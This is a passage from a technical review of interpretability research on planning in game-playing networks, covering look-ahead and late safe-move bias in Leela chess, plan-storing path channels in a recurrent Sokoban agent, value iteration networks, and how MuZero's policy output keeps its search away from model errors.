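The requirement for the intermediate layers is loose, because a move can rank first at one of them without any calculation behind it. In the example, four queen captures share 98% of the probability after layer 0, and three of them lose. That layer seems to give high probability to any capture by the queen, and one happens to be correct. With 14 intermediate layers, a move also has many chances to rank first. The correct move still ranked first after layer 13 in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, so in most of them it had already lost first place by then.

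### Signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues therefore had to show that look-ahead contributes to these intermediate answers, so they repeated the earlier patching experiments on the 5,597 suitable forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square weakened the network's preference for the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles, compared with the 5% expected if the landing square mattered no more than a random one.

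They also removed the weight in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example, it reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the future move therefore still supports the correct answer even where the output is wrong.

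Another experiment tested whether the intermediate answer itself depends on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. The table shows how often the move no longer ranked first at that layer after each intervention.

| Weights removed | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All the other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
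| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

Look-ahead through these two heads therefore seems necessary for a substantial minority of the intermediate answers. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes. But the correct move remained the network's first choice without the two weights in more than half of these puzzles, and this could also be because features of the current position were enough to identify it. The objection that Leela may recognise patterns spanning several moves applies here too, since the interventions are of the same kinds.

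### A late shift toward safe moves

The solution to a forgotten puzzle begins with a forcing move (a capture, a check or a sacrifice) in 98.3% of cases, while Leela's wrong answer is a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers are biased toward safe moves, which are usually sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these puzzles.

To measure this preference, they used terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated the change Δc(m) that the move causes in a term c. The preference of a layer is the average change under that layer's policy p:

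preference = Σₘ p(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose one move improves the player's king safety by 40 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and another reduces it by 20. A layer that assigns the first move a probability of 25% and the second 75% has a preference of −5. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, that layer's preference is +25.

On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is a correlation between depth and style, so the researchers also tried to reverse it.

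They used steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations. For each term and layer, they found the direction that most increases the final policy's preference for that term, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then moved the activations on all 64 squares along or against this direction. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats by adding a vector after layer 13 that was half as large as the average activation.

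On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. It fixed 519 failures and broke 129 correct solutions. The result was almost the same when the researchers chose the strength of the push on separate puzzles. The setting also recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles without adjustment.

The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. It must therefore do more than uncover answers that the last layers had overridden. A push toward forcing moves would improve almost any player's score on puzzles where the answer is nearly always a forcing move. (From the two recovery rates, one can work out that roughly 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten ones, or about two in five of Leela's failures.)

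Sandmann and colleagues tested this alternative by measuring how well each of 31 Stockfish terms separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Terms that made this distinction better also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms steered considerably better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, did only slightly better.

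Steering much earlier gave similar results. Steering after layer 2 toward exposing the opponent's king raised the share of solved puzzles to 92.1%. It barely changed the correct move's probability in the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. This fits the idea that steering weakens a late override, since steering that helped the network calculate should also have improved the intermediate answers.

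Together, these experiments make it likely that a late preference for safe moves causes many of the errors. They don't show how the layers implement this preference, as Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge. The Stockfish terms are only substitutes for whatever Leela represents, and they describe the position just one move later, so they would not clearly capture a preference that depends on later consequences. No one outside the group seems to have published a replication or a critique.

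### What the search would have taught

Leela's policy learned to match search results, so it could have learned to avoid these sacrifices because the search missed them. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the network's training.

On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The search would therefore have given the network the right training target. In 77.5% of cases, the network's output was further from that target than its policy after layer 13. The researchers think that these positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network applied a preference that is generally useful but wrong for these positions.

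The comparison with layer 13 needs some care because the researchers selected puzzles where the output is wrong and some earlier layer is right. Selecting puzzles that Leela answers correctly creates the opposite bias, and on those puzzles layer 13 was closer to the target in only 7.3% of cases. Overall, the last layer is a large improvement, adding about 600 Elo.

The search finds the correct move because of the value output. In training, the program scores every untried move in the position where the search starts as a certain win, so the search tries even moves with a low policy probability. In the example, the value output then gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and at most 0.3% after any other move. The capture's average value stays high, so the search keeps returning to it.

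With its normal playing settings, Leela needs more time to overcome the policy's error:

| Positions searched | Final policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The percentages are the shares of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move. The correction depends on accurate values. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search chose another move, the value output rated the position after the correct move as losing.

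### The value output before and after the move

Sandmann and colleagues applied the value output to the positions that different moves lead to. It favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, while the policy output ranks another move first in all of them. This does not necessarily mean that the value output has found the win and the policy output has missed it.

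But the two outputs received different inputs. The policy output was given the puzzle position and had to find the move, while the value output was given a position in which the player had already made it. The researchers therefore also recorded the value output's prediction for the puzzle position itself.

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
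| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a win the lowest probability of the three results, so neither the policy output nor the value output identifies the win from the same input. The rise from 21.6% to 75.6% comes from showing the network the first move of the solution.

Any comparison between a policy in one position and values one move later can produce the same impression, including Grupen and colleagues' divergence measure for small solved games. Such a comparison would score a network as misaligned if its policy and value outputs both missed a tactic and then both detected it one move later.

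In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value outputs for successive positions are still inconsistent. If a player can move to a position that is probably won, and will find that move, the present position is probably won too, but Leela's value output doesn't reflect this.

The figures are also evidence about whether Leela chooses moves by internally estimating the values of the next positions. If its policy relied on estimates as good as the network's value outputs when it is run on those positions, it would have chosen the correct move in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. Any internal estimates must therefore be much worse, or something else in the policy must outweigh them.

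### The one-move expansion

The value output assigns some probability to a win even in forgotten puzzles, and to a loss even in solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues explain this with the Bellman equation. They average the value output's predictions for the positions one move later, weighting each move by its probability in the policy output. They then compare this average, the network's one-move expansion, with the direct prediction for the current position.

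| Puzzles | Estimate | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Direct | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Forgotten | Expansion | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved | Direct | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved | Expansion | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

For the forgotten puzzles, the two estimates of the probability of a win differ by only 1.4 percentage points. The direct prediction gives a higher probability of a draw in both sets, by about 6 points in one and 8 in the other, probably because the outcome is harder to judge one move earlier.

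The expansion's estimate of a win can also be divided according to what Stockfish thinks of each move:

| Moves in the forgotten puzzles | Policy probability | Win after the move | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct move | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 points |
| Moves that roughly draw | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 points |
| Moves that give the player a slight edge | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 points |
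| Moves that give the opponent a slight edge | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 points |
| Losing moves | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 points |
| Other winning moves | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 points |

The policy gives the correct move only a sixth of the probability, but that move supplies 56% of the expected wins. If the policy gave it no probability and kept the other moves in proportion, the expansion would fall to about 12%. Whether Leela solves a puzzle depends only on the move its policy ranks first, while the value reflects the whole distribution. A policy can therefore miss the solution and still be consistent with a moderate chance of winning.

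### Agreement on average and in single puzzles

Similar averages don't show that the two estimates agree in each puzzle. If the direct predictions for two puzzles were 10% and 40% and the expansions were 40% and 10%, both averages would be 25%. Sandmann and colleagues report only averages for this check, but they also publish the final policy and the values after every move for six forgotten puzzles. The expansions in the next table are calculated from those figures.

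| Correct move | Highest probability at an intermediate layer | Final probability | Win, direct | Win, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 88.3% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Rook takes g7 | 82.7% | 31.6% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Pawn to g5 | 41.9% | 11.2% | 1.8% | 11.6% |
| Queen takes c8 | 72.8% | 28.7% | 12.3% | 28.9% |
| Rook takes g4 | 88.0% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Queen takes b1 | 62.9% | 36.0% | 8.3% | 35.8% |

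In all six, the direct prediction is lower than the expansion, by a factor of between 1.6 and 6. The value output is lower than the policy's remaining probability on the solution would justify. These are selected examples in which nearly every other move loses, so they may be unusual. But since the averages over all 8,648 puzzles almost match, the direct prediction must be higher than the expansion in many others. The average absolute difference per puzzle would measure how closely the two agree.

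The choice of policy in the expansion matters too, because Leela's value output learned from games in which a search chose the moves. In the forgotten puzzles, the search gives the correct move 93.1% of its visits. Weighting the next positions by these visits instead of by the policy output gives about a 71% chance of winning, which is approximate because the calculation multiplies averages. A value output that had learned these positions perfectly should predict about 71%, but Leela's predicts 21.6%.

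So successful training would not have produced the match between 21.6% and 23.0%. Both outputs are wrong about these positions, by similar amounts on average. The value output is also too low in the solved puzzles, where the same calculation gives about 85% and the direct prediction is 63.0%. Some of the error therefore seems to come from a general difficulty in recognising a tactical win before its first move. But the shortfall is about 50 points in the forgotten puzzles and only about 22 in the solved ones, which suggests that the two outputs tend to fail together.

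### Whether the late layers override both outputs

A failure shared by the policy and value heads would be easy to explain if the last layers of the trunk changed the information that both receive. The preference for safe moves could weaken the features that support a sacrifice, leaving the value head with less evidence of a win. This is plausible because Jenner and colleagues found that L12H12 affects both outputs in solved puzzles.

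The value output could also have missed the win independently of the policy output. It might rely mostly on material and king safety, which often look bad just before a successful sacrifice. Then no layer would have contained a prediction of a win for the last layers to override. The two outputs would fail on the same puzzles because such positions are difficult for both.

Reading the value head at intermediate layers could help decide between these explanations, but Sandmann and colleagues report no such test. Their tables for individual puzzles show the policy at every layer but only the final value. For the search experiments, they built a version of Leela that used the policy from layer 13 and the value output of the full network.

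If one override affects both outputs, a value lens should show the predicted chance of winning rise with the correct move's probability and then fall in the last layers. If the information never reached the value output, the predicted chance should stay low throughout. One would first have to test the lens on puzzles the network answers correctly, to check that it can detect a win at that depth.

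Steering offers a test that doesn't require a lens. The push after layer 13 acts on activations that both heads use, and it already recovers most of the forgotten puzzles. If it also raised the predicted chance of winning in those recovered puzzles from 21.6% toward 71%, the same late change would probably account for both errors. One would also have to apply the push to puzzles where the sacrifice fails, to check that it doesn't raise the predicted chance of winning in every position.

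The last layer alone probably can't explain most of the value output's error. In the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the correct move is 26.2% after layer 13 and 15.9% in the output. A value that matched the policy after layer 13 would therefore be only several points higher, at perhaps 30%. Any override that keeps the value output from reflecting a clear win would have to begin before the last layer, or affect the value much more strongly than the policy.

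## Plans inside a recurrent agent that solves Sokoban

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 learned from rewards alone, without a search program or a model of the game. Later researchers have traced how this kind of agent forms its plans, but they have studied its value output much less.

### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid of floor and wall squares and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can leave it stuck against a wall or block the way to another box. The right first push may therefore depend on what the player has to do 30 moves later. The agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gets 10 for finishing the level, and receives a small penalty for every step.

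The network has three recurrent layers that preserve the layout of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Before each action, the agent makes three passes, called ticks, through the three layers, and it carries the activations over to the next step. Each convolution in these layers moves information by only one square, but a pooled summary of the board reaches every square. A layer of 256 units then combines the activations from the last recurrent layer, and the policy and value outputs both use these units.

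After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' agent solved 99% of the test levels. On a harder set, making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start improved its success rate by about 5%. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not benefit from the extra steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent and found that the extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too soon without them. The agent also gains time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. Forcing it to wait six steps removed about 75% of the circles it made early in a level.

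### Decoding the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained another agent of the same design and looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact is labelled up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

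Their smallest linear probe uses the 32 activations at a single square. Since the correct answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives the average, in percent, of the F1 scores they published for the five answers. The last column is for probes given the board instead of the network's activations.

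| Fact | Squares the probe receives | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 1 | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3×3 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 1 | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3×3 | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat, because the fact that a square is empty floor is almost no help in predicting which way a box will cross it. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and the gap there is still more than 40 points. The network also seems to store each fact at the matching square, since including activations from the neighbouring squares improves the predictions little.

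### How plans form and change

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board after each tick. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grew at once.

The agent also revised its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box, and then switched to a longer route. In others, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and later redirected one of them. The agent found a way around when the researchers added a wall across a planned route, but it sometimes kept the old plan when they removed a wall and opened a shorter route.

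These examples come from levels that the researchers designed, so they don't show how often such revisions happen. Two measurements support the same conclusion. Across 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well during 15 extra ticks at the start. The researchers also built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor had length 2, but it needed three when the corridor had length 14.

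The delay is longer for longer corridors, as expected if a route has to grow backward from the far end, but it could also be that some other signal takes longer to travel. In the levels whose plans Bush and colleagues show, however, the decoded route does grow back along the corridor, and the agent changes its plan for the first box once the route reaches the entrance.

### Making the agent follow an inserted plan

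To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe has 32 weights for each answer, and adding these to the activations at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the direction to take at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

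| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak, since random changes of the same size worked nearly a third of the time. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses what the probes found. Inserting only the direction, without "never" on the short route, was less successful, particularly for the agent's own route. Part of the effect therefore comes from marking the short route "never".

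In another experiment, Bush and colleagues improved the agent's play on a set of 200 levels, each with a corridor that could be blocked. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time. In some tests, they inserted only a future step into the corridor, with no instruction about the box. When they did this at layer 2, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. It must have worked out from the inserted step that its usual first push would be a mistake, which is better evidence of evaluation than following an inserted arrow.

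Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels that require long plans. Inserting a new direction for a box changed the next push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often refused pushes that would have trapped the box, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Inserting a new direction for the agent's own movement succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser measure.

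### Channels that store routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the agent's plan can largely be read directly from the network's channels, without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three recurrent layers and found that many of them each represent movement in one direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. They classified 59 channels as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine directions.

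Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for one square. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

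Four of the other channels, one for each direction, mark the next action at the agent's square. Another four copy that action to every square, and the policy output uses these copies. Overwriting the copies made the agent switch to a chosen action in 99.7% of cases. Overwriting the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than intervening with the earlier probes.

### How the network extends and selects routes

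Because single channels represent directions, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out much of the planning procedure from the weights connecting these channels. The network's first layers activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Convolution kernels in the recurrent layers then extend each route one square at a time. For a "right" channel, one kernel copies activation to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box, and another copies it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation between directions, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

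Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along a route that has hit a wall, weakening that route and letting an alternative emerge. When the researchers made the negative activations positive, one route ran through a wall. In a larger test, this change prevented a neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because negative activations in short-term channels also have other uses.

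Short-term box channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.5 and "right" has 0.4, and at each tick each falls by half of the other's activation. After one tick they are at 0.3 and 0.15, and after two, 0.225 and 0. The real channels also reinforce themselves, so the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the two channels left both routes active.

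This changes the conclusion Taufeeque and colleagues reached with low confidence in 2024, that the agent did not search. They had found no sign that it represented several plans at once or had a way to choose between them, but their probes had missed both. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random weights, and they found the inhibition in most of them.

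The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its choice of route for no good reason.

### A score for a route is not a value

The activation of a path channel works somewhat like an action value. It belongs to one square and direction, it falls when the route leads to a wall, and the agent usually chooses the direction with the higher activation. The researchers describe it as a learned value function, but it doesn't measure how much reward a route will bring.

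They showed this with a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with both routes already represented except for the last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because that route had a higher activation when it connected. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. In ordinary play the agent prefers short routes because they usually connect first, not because their activations include the penalty for each step.

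An accurate value output must be lower for the longer route. Suppose this is the last box and every step is a push. With the agent's penalty of 0.1 per step and discount factor of 0.97, finishing in 7 steps has a value of 8.5 and finishing in 13 has a value of 6.5. A planner that compared these values would choose the shorter route, regardless of how much of each route it had already planned.

The agent therefore only partly fits the account in which a network chooses moves by estimating the values of the resulting positions. It compares routes, but by a score that reflects whether a route connects and how strong its activations have become. A path activation concerns one box at one square, while the value output is a single prediction for the whole level, including the boxes the agent will move much later.

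### What researchers have measured on the value output

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues seems to contain the only direct measurement. They trained linear probes on the recurrent layers to predict the value output and reported the share of the output's variation that each probe explained.

| Input to the probe | Variation explained, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Activations at every square | 97.7% to 99.7% |
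| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| Activations at one square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

The first result is expected, because the network computes its value output from the last of these layers. The second is more informative, because the averages are almost enough to predict the value output even though they discard the location of every box, wall and route. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will still step on. This would work well because the number of remaining steps largely determines the return. A finishing reward of 10 is worth 4.1 if it comes on the 30th step and 3.0 if it comes on the 40th. The later study includes a similar guess, that the value output counts active squares in the path channels.

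Neither study tested this guess by changing the activations. The averages also contain other information about value, such as the number of empty targets, which some channels mark. One could separate this information from plan length by comparing positions with the same number of boxes left but different planned routes. If the probe still explained most of the variation within each group, plan length would be the more likely source.

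The researchers also checked whether the probes for single squares gave the values of separate plans and found no such pattern. This fits the later finding that routes compete through their activations, but a linear probe trained on the value of the whole level is poorly suited to detecting a separate value for each route.

In the experiments on the next-action channels, four channels were enough to control the policy output almost completely. Knowing that the agent will step left next is little help in predicting how many steps remain, so the value output must use other information from the last recurrent layer, even though both outputs go through the same 256 units. This evidence is indirect, and both outputs may still depend on one plan, with the policy output using the plan's first step and the value output using its length.

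Inserting a plan would test whether the value output uses it. These studies scored their interventions by what the agent did, and nobody seems to have published the effect on the value output. One could insert the long route in one of Bush and colleagues' levels and record the value before the agent moves. If the long route takes 13 steps instead of 7, as in the example above, the value should fall by about 2 points if it depends on the plan, and hardly change if the network estimates distances for it directly from the board. As a control, one could overwrite only the four channels that the policy output uses. This should change the next action but leave the value about the same, because the stored plan would still be there.

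It is also unknown whether extra steps before the first move make the value output more accurate. The published experiments on thinking time measured levels solved, the timing of pushes and the accuracy of decoded plans. The value probes can't show this, because their training data left out the first five steps of every episode, when the plan is still forming. The probes also predicted the value output rather than the return the agent went on to earn.

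To measure how much extra thinking steps improve the value output, one could record it after each extra step, then let the agent play on and compare each prediction with the return. Because thinking time also changes how the agent plays, and therefore the true value, each prediction would need its own continuation, starting after the same number of extra steps. The most useful levels would be those the agent solves only with extra time. If the value output depends on the plan, it should rise at about the tick when the plan's last route connects.

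## Networks built to plan with a learned model

The Sokoban agent learned its planning procedure in training, so researchers had to infer from its activations what the policy and value outputs contribute. In other agents, the designers wrote the planning procedure, and training supplied only the quantities the procedure uses. Because the roles of policy and value are known in these agents, they show what the methods described so far would find in a system that is known to plan.

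### Value iteration inside a network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a network whose layers carry out a classic planning algorithm, value iteration. It starts with a value of zero for every position and repeats two steps:

Qₙ(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · Vₙ(s′)

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Qₙ(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to position s′, and the sum runs over all s′. On a map divided into squares, one convolution with a channel for each action computes the first line for every square at once. Taking the largest value across the channels at each square computes the second line. The network applies these two steps K times with the same weights.

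Suppose γ is 0.9 and stepping onto the goal of a corridor earns a reward of 1. After one repetition, the square beside the goal has a value of 1. The next square gets 0.9 after two, and the one after that gets 0.81 after three. A square ten steps away stays at zero until the tenth repetition, so larger maps need a larger K.

Earlier layers turn the picture of the map into the rewards R. After the last repetition, the network passes the action values at the agent's square as features to a final layer, which outputs the policy. The network therefore computes values first and chooses an action by comparing them.

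In the main experiment, the network learned by copying shortest paths, so it never received a target for its values. The rewards it learned were strongly negative at obstacles, high at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The convolution has the same weights at every square and can't represent a wall that blocks a move, so the network used negative rewards to discourage paths through obstacles. Its internal values are therefore solutions to a learned problem, and they could differ a good deal from the true returns and still lead to the right moves.

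Tamar and colleagues compared the network with two ordinary convolutional networks on new maps:

| Map | Value iteration network reaches the goal | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network got slightly more individual moves right than the planning network (91% against 89%), but its mistakes more often kept it from reaching the goal. Measuring only single-move accuracy would therefore have hidden the benefit of planning.

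A probe on the final layer's input would detect action values for only one square and no plan for the rest of the map, even though the layers just before it contain a value for every square. The same could be true of the Procgen actors.

### How MuZero plans

A value iteration network needs a problem small enough to assign a value to every position. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead searches selectively, and it learns to predict the effects of moves without receiving the rules. It chooses a move in four steps:

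1. A representation function encodes the recent positions or screens as a hidden state s⁰.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and computes the next hidden state and the reward for that move.
3. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from each hidden state.
4. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions, with hidden states in place of real positions.

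AlphaZero's search uses the rules at every position, but MuZero's has a list of legal moves only for the position where it starts. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. MuZero's policy output partly replaces the rules there. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the search still works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

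For training, the program takes a stretch of a real game and encodes only its first position. It then applies the dynamics function to the next five moves that the players made, which gives six hidden states including the first. The loss compares the predictions from each with what happened at that point in the game:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in the brackets are the errors in the reward r, the value v and the policy p after k moves. The targets for r, v and p are the observed reward u, the later return z and the search probabilities π. In board games, z is the result of the game. Training on these errors adjusts all three functions together. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

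### What the hidden state has to keep

This loss doesn't require a hidden state to resemble the board. If two positions have the same policy, value and reward now and after any sequence of moves, the network can encode them identically. It can't merge two positions merely because they have the same best move and value now, since these may differ one move later. A hidden state therefore needs more information than the current policy and value require, but often less than the full position contains.

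This makes a failed probe hard to interpret. If a probe can't find a particular piece in the hidden state, the learned model may be poor, or the piece may not affect any later prediction.

It also complicates comparisons between hidden states. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They encoded every position of a successful run directly, then encoded only the first and predicted the rest with the dynamics function. The two paths lay in completely different regions of hidden-state space. A probe trained on directly encoded positions could therefore fail on predicted ones, and a similarity index could show a large difference between the two sets of hidden states, even if both led to the same outputs.

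The directly encoded states were grouped by value, with low values on one side and high values on the other. This could mean that the value output shapes the representation more than the policy output does. It could equally reflect how the car moves, because positions a few moves apart in MountainCar also have similar values.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to reconstruct the board or screen from MuZero's hidden state. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the reconstructions stayed accurate for a few predicted moves but were blurry after 20. In the video game Breakout, the decoder failed to reconstruct the ball even from the current screen's hidden state, before any prediction, yet the agent played about as well as one trained without a decoder. The ball may be missing because it covers only a few pixels and so adds little to the decoder's error. The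 successful reconstructions are weaker evidence about ordinary MuZero, because the training loss included the decoder's error, which encouraged the hidden states to retain visual information.

### Testing the model on unlikely moves

A planner has to judge moves that it would not normally play. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model can do this in Breakout and two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They started from real positions, summed the discounted rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions, and compared the total with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The sum leaves out the value output, so the comparison measures only the learned model's errors.

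In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. If the model predicts a total reward of 8 for a sequence of actions that drops the pole after five steps, the error is about 3. A model trained mostly on good play could easily make this mistake.

The errors for the agent's own policy were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps covered in training. He and colleagues then evaluated every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. In all three games, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agent's play became less varied.

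Another test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. Searching longer with such a model may not help, because it doesn't assign higher values to better play.

### How the policy output protects the search

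To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy output in the search with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value output with random play inside the model so the results would depend on the model. With equal probabilities, the search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

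With the policy output restored, searching in the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout, searching in the learned model never beat the policy alone.

A good policy output helps any search by directing it to promising moves. A search that uses the true rules can make up for much of the loss of this guidance by running more simulations, but with the learned model, the gap between guided and unguided search did not close quickly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. He et al. suggest that the policy output also keeps the search on moves where the model is accurate. They checked this directly only in Cart Pole, at an early stage of training, and found that the model's errors were smaller on the sequences the search tried when the policy output guided it.

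The protection comes from the search formula given earlier, which picks the move with the highest Q + U. Suppose there are two moves, A and B. The search correctly values A at 0.6, while the network would wrongly value B at 0.9. The search tries A first, an untried move has a Q of 0, and c is 1.25.

| Policy output | When the search first tries B |
|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | Fourth simulation |
| A 99%, B 1% | After about 2,500 simulations |

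In the first case, the search soon finds the false 0.9 and prefers B from then on. In the second, a search of 50 simulations, MuZero's usual number for Atari, never encounters the error. (The calculation leaves out MuZero's rescaling of values and the random exploration it adds in training.)

Guei and colleagues found that MuZero played Breakout and Ms. Pacman worse with thousands of simulations than with hundreds, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the predicted values. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations kept helping, perhaps partly because the value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over a sequence of moves reduced the error. Averaging made no difference in Pong because the errors tended to have the same sign.

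### What planning contributes to MuZero

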